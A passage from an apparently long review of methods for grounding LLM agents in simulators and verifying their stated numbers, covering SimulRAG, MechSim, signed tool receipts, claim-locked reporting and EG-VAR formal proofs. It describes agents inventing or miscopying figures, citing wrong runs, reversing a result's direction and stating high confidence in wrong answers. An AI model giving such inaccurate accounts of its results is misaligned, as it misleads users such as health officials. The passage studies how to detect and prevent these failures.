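Xu and colleagues nevertheless report good results. They tested SimulRAG with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (replaced by Claude Haiku 4.5 in some tests) on 2,200 questions about climate, influenza and city traffic. On average, its answers contained 30.4% more true claims than the strongest conventional retrieval method's, and the proportion of claims that were true was 16.3% higher. Skipping the claims with high confidence made little difference. Checking 45% of the claims raised the F1 score by 14.1 points, and checking the rest added only 2.2.

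Xu and colleagues also compared SimulRAG with an ordinary agent that ran the simulator before answering. They told one version of this agent to make more claims. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

| Method | Climate: share of claims true | Climate: true claims per answer | Influenza: share of claims true | Influenza: true claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator first, short answer | 97.1% | 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.5 |
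| Simulator first, long answer | 39.5% | 9.0 | 55.9% | 14.7 |
| SimulRAG | 85.4% | 9.6 | 90.2% | 18.7 |

Asking the ordinary agent for a longer answer about climate cut the share of true claims from 97.1% to 39.5%. A claim had to be both correct and relevant to count as true, so some of the claims that failed were merely irrelevant, but the drop is still large. SimulRAG avoided most of this drop, but the short climate answers still had the fewest false claims, roughly 0.1 each compared with 1.6 for SimulRAG.

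A long answer also tends to include claims that the simulator can't test. SimulRAG used GPT-4o to check for these claims, and the check flagged 34.5% of the claims about climate, 41% of those about influenza and 50.4% of those about traffic. Human reviewers agreed with most of GPT-4o's judgments.

Some of the benchmark's reference answers go further than the simulation supports. In one traffic question, a city lowers its speed limit to protect pedestrians and gives its main junction priority signals. The simulator calculates travel times, idling and carbon dioxide emissions, but the reference answer also includes the unsupported conclusion that the plan improves pedestrian safety. A system that repeats this conclusion is scored as making a true claim. The influenza answers give a median peak, such as 2,234 hospital cases, without a range, although the simulator's results vary randomly between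 runs. A system can therefore match these answers perfectly without mentioning uncertainty.

### Explaining why a result arose

Users often want to know why a number changed as well as by how much. *Simulate, Reason, Decide* (Yang, Li and Rodríguez, 2026) gives the example of a simulator that predicts fewer infections at the peak if schools close. The reason could be less transmission between children, less travel, or an assumption about who meets whom. The paper's system, MechSim, is meant to distinguish these explanations.

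MechSim first represents the simulator as a graph. Its nodes are quantities, such as the number of infected people, and its arrows are the processes that connect them, labelled with the assumptions they need. In an SIR model, the arrow from susceptible to infected depends on the assumption that everyone mixes equally. MechSim then reruns the simulator with one parameter or assumption $\phi$ changed from $\phi_1$ to $\phi_2$, and measures the change in the average outcome $y$:

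$$\text{Sensitivity}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi_2}[y] - \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1}[y].$$

In a COVID-19 example, replacing permanent immunity with 180-day immunity raised the peak by 22.3%. Replacing equal mixing with a contact network raised it by 14.9%. A range based only on $R_0$ would not account for either effect.

An LLM writes the explanation from the graph, the reruns and relevant scientific papers. Another LLM checks that each claim follows a path in the graph, agrees with the papers and fits any reruns. If a claim fails, the explanation goes back for revision.

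This could stop the health officer's agent from concluding that the hospital would cope. In a sample explanation about closing schools and working from home, MechSim points out that the SIR model can't represent hospital occupancy. A model that includes hospitals predicts a need for 12,400 beds where only 3,000 exist. MechSim also notes that because the SIR model assumes equal mixing, closing schools in the model also reduces contacts between adults, which may exaggerate the closure's effect.

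Checks on the reasoning don't guarantee correct figures, and two in the same explanation are doubtful. The explanation gives an SIR peak of about 180,000 infected people out of 500,000, with an $R_0$ of 2.8 and contacts halved. The formula for $i_{\max}$ gives only about 138,000 even without the reduction in contacts. The explanation also reports 11,200 deaths from the SIR model, which doesn't include deaths. Calibration might account for the first figure and a death rate applied afterwards for the second, but a reader can't tell from the explanation.

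Yang and colleagues compared MechSim with three other reasoning methods on COVID-19, measles and supply chains, giving every method the same simulation outputs. LLM judges scored the explanations, and MechSim came first or tied for first in 31 of 36 comparisons. The scoring may have favoured MechSim, because the judges' instructions named the method behind each explanation and part of the score depended on agreement with the kind of graph that MechSim uses.

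Choosing policies was a more objective test. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 82% of MechSim's top three COVID-19 policies were among the best, compared with 63% to 71% for the other methods. For measles, MechSim scored 61% and one of the other methods scored 72%. Yang and colleagues used a more detailed simulator to determine which policies were best, so these scores measure agreement between simulators. They did use real data to test how well MechSim could choose a simulator for forecasting COVID-19 deaths and shop sales, and it usually matched or beat the other methods.

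### Stated confidence and user trust

An agent could also warn users by stating how confident it is. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied how tools affect the stated confidence of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. They looked at questions the model got wrong both with and without tools, where its confidence should have been low. On one set of general-knowledge questions, average confidence rose from 86% without tools to 97% after training with web search. On a set of mathematics problems, it fell from 97% to 89% after training with a tool that runs code.

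Xuan and colleagues attribute the fall to the exact feedback from running code. A deterministic simulator also gives exact feedback, so it might have a similar effect, but they didn't test one. In any case, 89% confidence in wrong answers is too high to be a useful warning to users.

Users may not be sceptical enough to make up for this. Belem and colleagues cite studies in which more confident answers changed people's beliefs more and led them to rely too heavily on models. Okumura describes older research on automated systems in aviation and medicine, where people were especially likely to skip their own checks when they had a lot to think about. A health officer in the middle of an epidemic also has a lot to think about.

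People may also trust an answer more because a simulator produced it. The specialists in the crystallization study found the simulation-backed answers much more helpful, but those answers were also more specific, so the ratings don't show whether the simulator's involvement itself made a difference. An experiment could test this by showing people the same answers, some of them wrong, with and without a note that a simulator produced the figures. If people accepted more of the wrong answers when they saw the note, the simulator's reputation would be adding to the risk.

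## Checking each stated number against the simulator's record

Software can check an answer automatically if it can find out where each number came from. That history is the number's provenance. For a grounded agent, it should identify a particular run, its input file and the line of output that contains the number. Suppose the agent tells the health officer, "The contact cut lowers the peak from 15.3% to 6.3%." The record behind that sentence would be:

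| Number in the answer | Run | Infection rate in the input file | Line in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.3% | 1 | 0.20 per day | Largest share infected: 0.153 |
| 6.3% | 2 | 0.15 per day | Largest share infected: 0.063 |

Anyone can check the record by rerunning the simulator. It is harder to connect the sentence to the record reliably.

### Asking the model to cite

The simplest design is to tell the LLM to add a reference after each number, such as "6.3% (run 2, largest share infected)". This helps a person check the answer, but an LLM can cite the wrong run as easily as it can state the wrong number. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested agents that write research reports with references. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest on the paper's fact check, at 77%, while OpenAI's models scored between 39% and 59%. Models that cited more tended to do worse. A simulator's report is more precise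 than most sources, so citations to it may be more reliable.

Training can improve citations. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, trained a small model to answer questions about images. For each sentence it writes, the model names the tool call and the evidence behind it, and indicates whether the sentence quotes the evidence, condenses it or infers something from it. After training on examples, the model's traceability score was 77.5%. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 93.6%, with answers getting no reward if any of their references failed a check.

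Software can also check the references. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the program that executes the tools writes a signed receipt for every call, containing key facts from the output. The LLM can't forge a receipt because it doesn't have the signing key. It cites a receipt for each claim, and a program compares the two. If the agent cited run 2 for a peak of 4.2%, the program would find 0.063 on the receipt and flag the mismatch.

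Basu tested this on 1,200 responses with planted errors and 600 without. The system caught 91% of the errors and raised false alarms on 4% of the clean responses. Rules that look for suspicious text patterns, as Grid-Mind's scan does, caught 35% and raised false alarms on 8%. The 91% may be slightly too high, because Basu planted six kinds of error in equal numbers and the detection rates for the six average 87%. Real errors may also be harder to catch than planted ones.

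### Searching the logs for each number

A program can instead search the simulator's output for every number in the answer, without relying on the LLM's references. *Nomad* (2026) uses rules of this kind to score AI-written reports. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a research agent whose software compares every number in a results table with the measured values. The software allows a 1% difference for rounding and replaces unmatched numbers with dashes.

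For the health officer's answer, the search would find 0.153 and 0.063 and accept both. But it would also wrongly accept "lowers the peak from 79.7% to 58.3%", because both figures are in the reports as the share ever infected. Even an invented number could match by accident. If each run prints three population shares a day for a year, the two runs contain 2,190 numbers, while there are only 1,001 one-decimal percentages from 0.0 to 100.0.

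In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) took 211 results reported in papers written by AI research agents and checked them by hand against the agents' files. They found 53 without proper support. In 47 of those cases, the number was in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run.

They used this comparison to test a stricter checker, which also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the file. To guard against accidental matches, the checker repeats the search with ten nearby numbers (6.1% and 6.5%, for instance, for 6.3%) and confirms the original only if it scores better than all ten. They also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the closest matches and asked it to judge each number.

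| Method | Unsupported numbers accepted | Supported numbers not confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the number anywhere | 50 of 53 (94%) | 0 of 158 |
| Checker that compares the context | 7 of 53 (13%) | 80 of 158 (51%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19 of 53 (36%) | About 5% |

The checker would do worse on whole papers than on this sample, which contained extra numbers it had confirmed. Overall, it confirms only about a third of supported numbers. On claims the researchers had not used for tuning, the two stricter methods both accepted 52 numbers, and 51 of those had proper support.

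Matching stated numbers to the record should be easier for a single simulator than for research papers, where each agent invents its own file format. If the simulator always prints the peak under the same label, a developer can configure the checker to read the value from there.

### Letting code insert the numbers

The LLM can write a placeholder such as "peak of run 2", which ordinary code replaces with 6.3%, so the LLM can't miscopy the number.

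*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes a variant in which the LLM writes each number with a tag identifying a database entry. The program that displays the answer compares the number with that entry and adds a verification mark if they agree. Only this program can add the mark, so the LLM can't get one by writing "verified". However, the comparison ignores the rest of the sentence, so the LLM could correctly tag 58.3% as the share ever infected but call it the peak in the text, and the number would still be marked as verified.

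An answer can also use the right numbers but reverse their meaning, as in "the cut raises the peak from 6.3% to 15.3%". Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance Before Prose*, tested how often this happens in short reports on clinical trials. In one condition, the LLM chose which results to report and code inserted them into a template. In another, which they call claim-locked reporting, code fixed each claim's source, numbers, direction and permitted strength, and the LLM then wrote only the connecting text. People read 120 reports from each method without knowing which method had produced them.

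| Method | Reports that stated a clear direction | Direction reversed |
|---|---|---|
| LLM writes freely | 117 | 14 (12.0%) |
| LLM chooses results, code inserts them | 119 | 17 (14.3%) |
| Code fixes the whole claim | 116 | 0 |

Using code to insert only the numbers therefore did nothing to prevent reversals. Using code to insert the whole claim prevented them by design, because the code took the correct direction from the data. For the epidemic, code would compare 0.153 with 0.063 and write "lowers the peak from 15.3% to 6.3%".

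Claim-locked reporting can also be faster. In a separate test on brain-scan reports, claim-locked reports took 77 seconds each, compared with 112 for free writing and 295 for writing a draft and then having an LLM check it. But someone has to define every kind of claim in advance.

### EG-VAR and formal proof

The strictest design requires a formal proof. Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, published such a system, EG-VAR, in July 2026. It relies on Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof mechanically. Ren built EG-VAR for questions about data tables, but a simulator's report could take the place of a table. Applied to the epidemic, it would work as follows:

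1. An LLM translates the question into a formal statement with blanks for the answer: "The largest share infected was *x* in run 1 and *y* in run 2, and *y* is smaller than *x*."
2. The LLM calls tools to look up the values. Ordinary software executes the calls and records each result as a fact that a proof may use. The LLM can't add facts of this kind.
3. The LLM fills in the blanks with 15.3% and 6.3% and writes a proof. Besides the recorded facts, the proof can use rules prepared for that source, such as "the line 'Largest share infected' gives the peak of the epidemic".
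4. Lean checks the proof. If it finds an error, the LLM can try again, up to a fixed number of steps.
5. If a proof passes, the system labels the answer VERIFIED and saves the proof, which anyone can recheck without an LLM. Otherwise, the system abstains, meaning that it gives no answer.

Ren proves two theorems about VERIFIED answers. The "no unsupported outputs" theorem guarantees that every observation in the proof came from a tool call that the software executed. Any other assumption must come from Lean's standard axioms, EG-VAR's own library or the rules for that source. The "no deductive errors" theorem guarantees that Lean has checked every step from those assumptions to the answer. Both theorems hold no matter what the LLM writes, but they depend on the tools and rules being right, and they don't guarantee that the formal statement means the same as the user's question.

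Ren tested EG-VAR with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 120 questions about tables from TableBench. Using formal statements prepared in advance, it answered all 120 correctly. The same model with the same tools but no proof checker answered 114 correctly (95%). Part of this gap comes from the prepared statements, which had already settled what each question meant. For example, when one question asked which "time" had the lowest magnitude, the prepared statement specified a date, but the agent without the checker gave a time of day.

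In a second test, Ren changed tables to contradict well-known facts. One table gave Egypt a population of 12. Sonnet looked up that figure and Yemen's 25,252,000, but still answered that Egypt had more people. EG-VAR followed the table on all 20 questions in each of two sets, while Sonnet with tools alone did so on 16 and 18. Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, got all 40 right with tools alone, so not every model needs a proof checker to avoid this mistake.

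In normal use, nobody has prepared a formal statement for the user's question, so Ren repeated the 120 questions and had Sonnet write the statements too.

| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| Correct | 101 |
| Different answer because the question was ambiguous | 5 |
| Different answer because the benchmark was faulty | 2 |
| Wrong answer because the formal statement was wrong | 4 (3.3%) |
| No answer | 8 |

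All four wrong answers carried the VERIFIED label. One of the questions was about the average market value of the top five oil and gas companies, but the formal statement left out "top five", so Lean correctly checked a proof about the wrong set of companies.

Ren reports a lower rate of such errors, 1.7%, for Claude Opus. But Opus attempted only the nine questions where Sonnet had made one of these errors or failed to finish, so the figure excludes any errors Opus might have made on the other 111.

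Sonnet also got fewer questions right with the full system (101) than with tools alone (114). Counting all the ambiguous and faulty questions as correct would raise the full system's total to only 108. EG-VAR made answers much easier to audit but, in this test, no more accurate.

### An accurate record of the wrong run

All of these designs would accept a correctly copied number from a run with the wrong inputs. Suppose the agent again misreads "by 25%" as "to 25%" and enters an infection rate of 0.05. The disease dies out, so the peak is the 10 people infected at the start, or 0.01% of the town. The agent reports that the cut lowers the peak from 15.3% to 0.01%. This number passes the check because the run exists and its report lists 0.01% as the peak. The table compares this mistake with three others.

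| Would the design stop it? | Invented peak of 4.2% | Share ever infected given as the peak | Fall described as a rise | Peak from the run with the wrong infection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM cites, with no check | No | No | No | No |
| Search for the number anywhere | Sometimes | No | No | No |
| LLM chooses results, code inserts them | Yes | No | No | No |
| Code fixes the whole claim | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
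| Formal proof of a correctly translated claim | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A formal statement could also require the infection rate in run 2 to be three quarters of the rate in run 1, so that Lean would reject any proof based on the run at 0.05. But this is another input-fidelity check with the same weakness, since an LLM that misread the request would probably write "one quarter" in the formal statement too. Gurram's tests of tool-using agents reject a value copied from a call about the wrong thing only because the test specifies the correct call in advance.

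The officer could still catch the mistake if the answer showed each run's infection rate beside its peak.

### Rounding, derived figures and words

A checker needs a rule for rounding, and any rule has drawbacks. Requiring an exact match would reject 15.3% when the simulator prints 0.15348. A 1% tolerance would accept it, but would also accept the pH of 2.750 that GPT-5.1 gave when PHREEQC printed 2.751. Solatorio suggests that data providers publish their own rules, such as an exact match for drug doses and one decimal place for economic growth.

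Many useful figures aren't in any report. The 59% fall in the peak, for instance, comes from dividing the difference between two peaks by the larger one. Gurram's checker allows averages, minimums, maximums, ranges and unit conversions. But the more formulas a checker tries, the more likely a wrong number is to match one of their results by accident.

Recording the formula is safer. *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that links each number in a paper to its formula, then to a table, an output file and the code that produced it. EG-VAR makes the formula part of the formal statement, so Lean checks the arithmetic too. Neither method ensures that the conclusion is sound. When Ifargan and colleagues let their system choose its own research questions, two of its ten papers had fundamental errors,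 and one of those misinterpreted a correct analysis.

Statements without numbers, such as "the hospital would cope", are harder to check because a search for numbers misses them. Claim-locked reporting restricts such statements by limiting how strongly the LLM may word each claim. In Fan and colleagues' brain-scan reports, it reduced strongly worded sentences without a qualification to 0.75 per report, compared with 2.95 for free writing and 2.25 for the template. Some remained because the LLM still wrote the connecting text.

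### When to withhold an answer

Developers also have to decide what the user sees when a check fails. Solatorio would still show the number, but without a verification mark or with a warning. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* recommends withholding the numbers and explaining what went wrong. It also proposes measuring how often a system does this when verification fails.

Withholding every unconfirmed number can hide a lot of correct information. In a sample that Alfaqeeh and colleagues kept separate from development, 19 of the 31 numbers their checker left unconfirmed were properly supported. EG-VAR abstained on one question because its rules for that table didn't cover the necessary calculation, while an agent with tools alone happened to answer correctly.

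The best choice depends on why the check failed. If the agent miscopied the peak or gave it the wrong tag, the software can show the officer the correct value from the report instead. If the checker can't interpret a derived figure, it can show the figure as unconfirmed, along with the simulator outputs the agent used. If the run failed, no valid result exists, so the agent should abstain and explain why.
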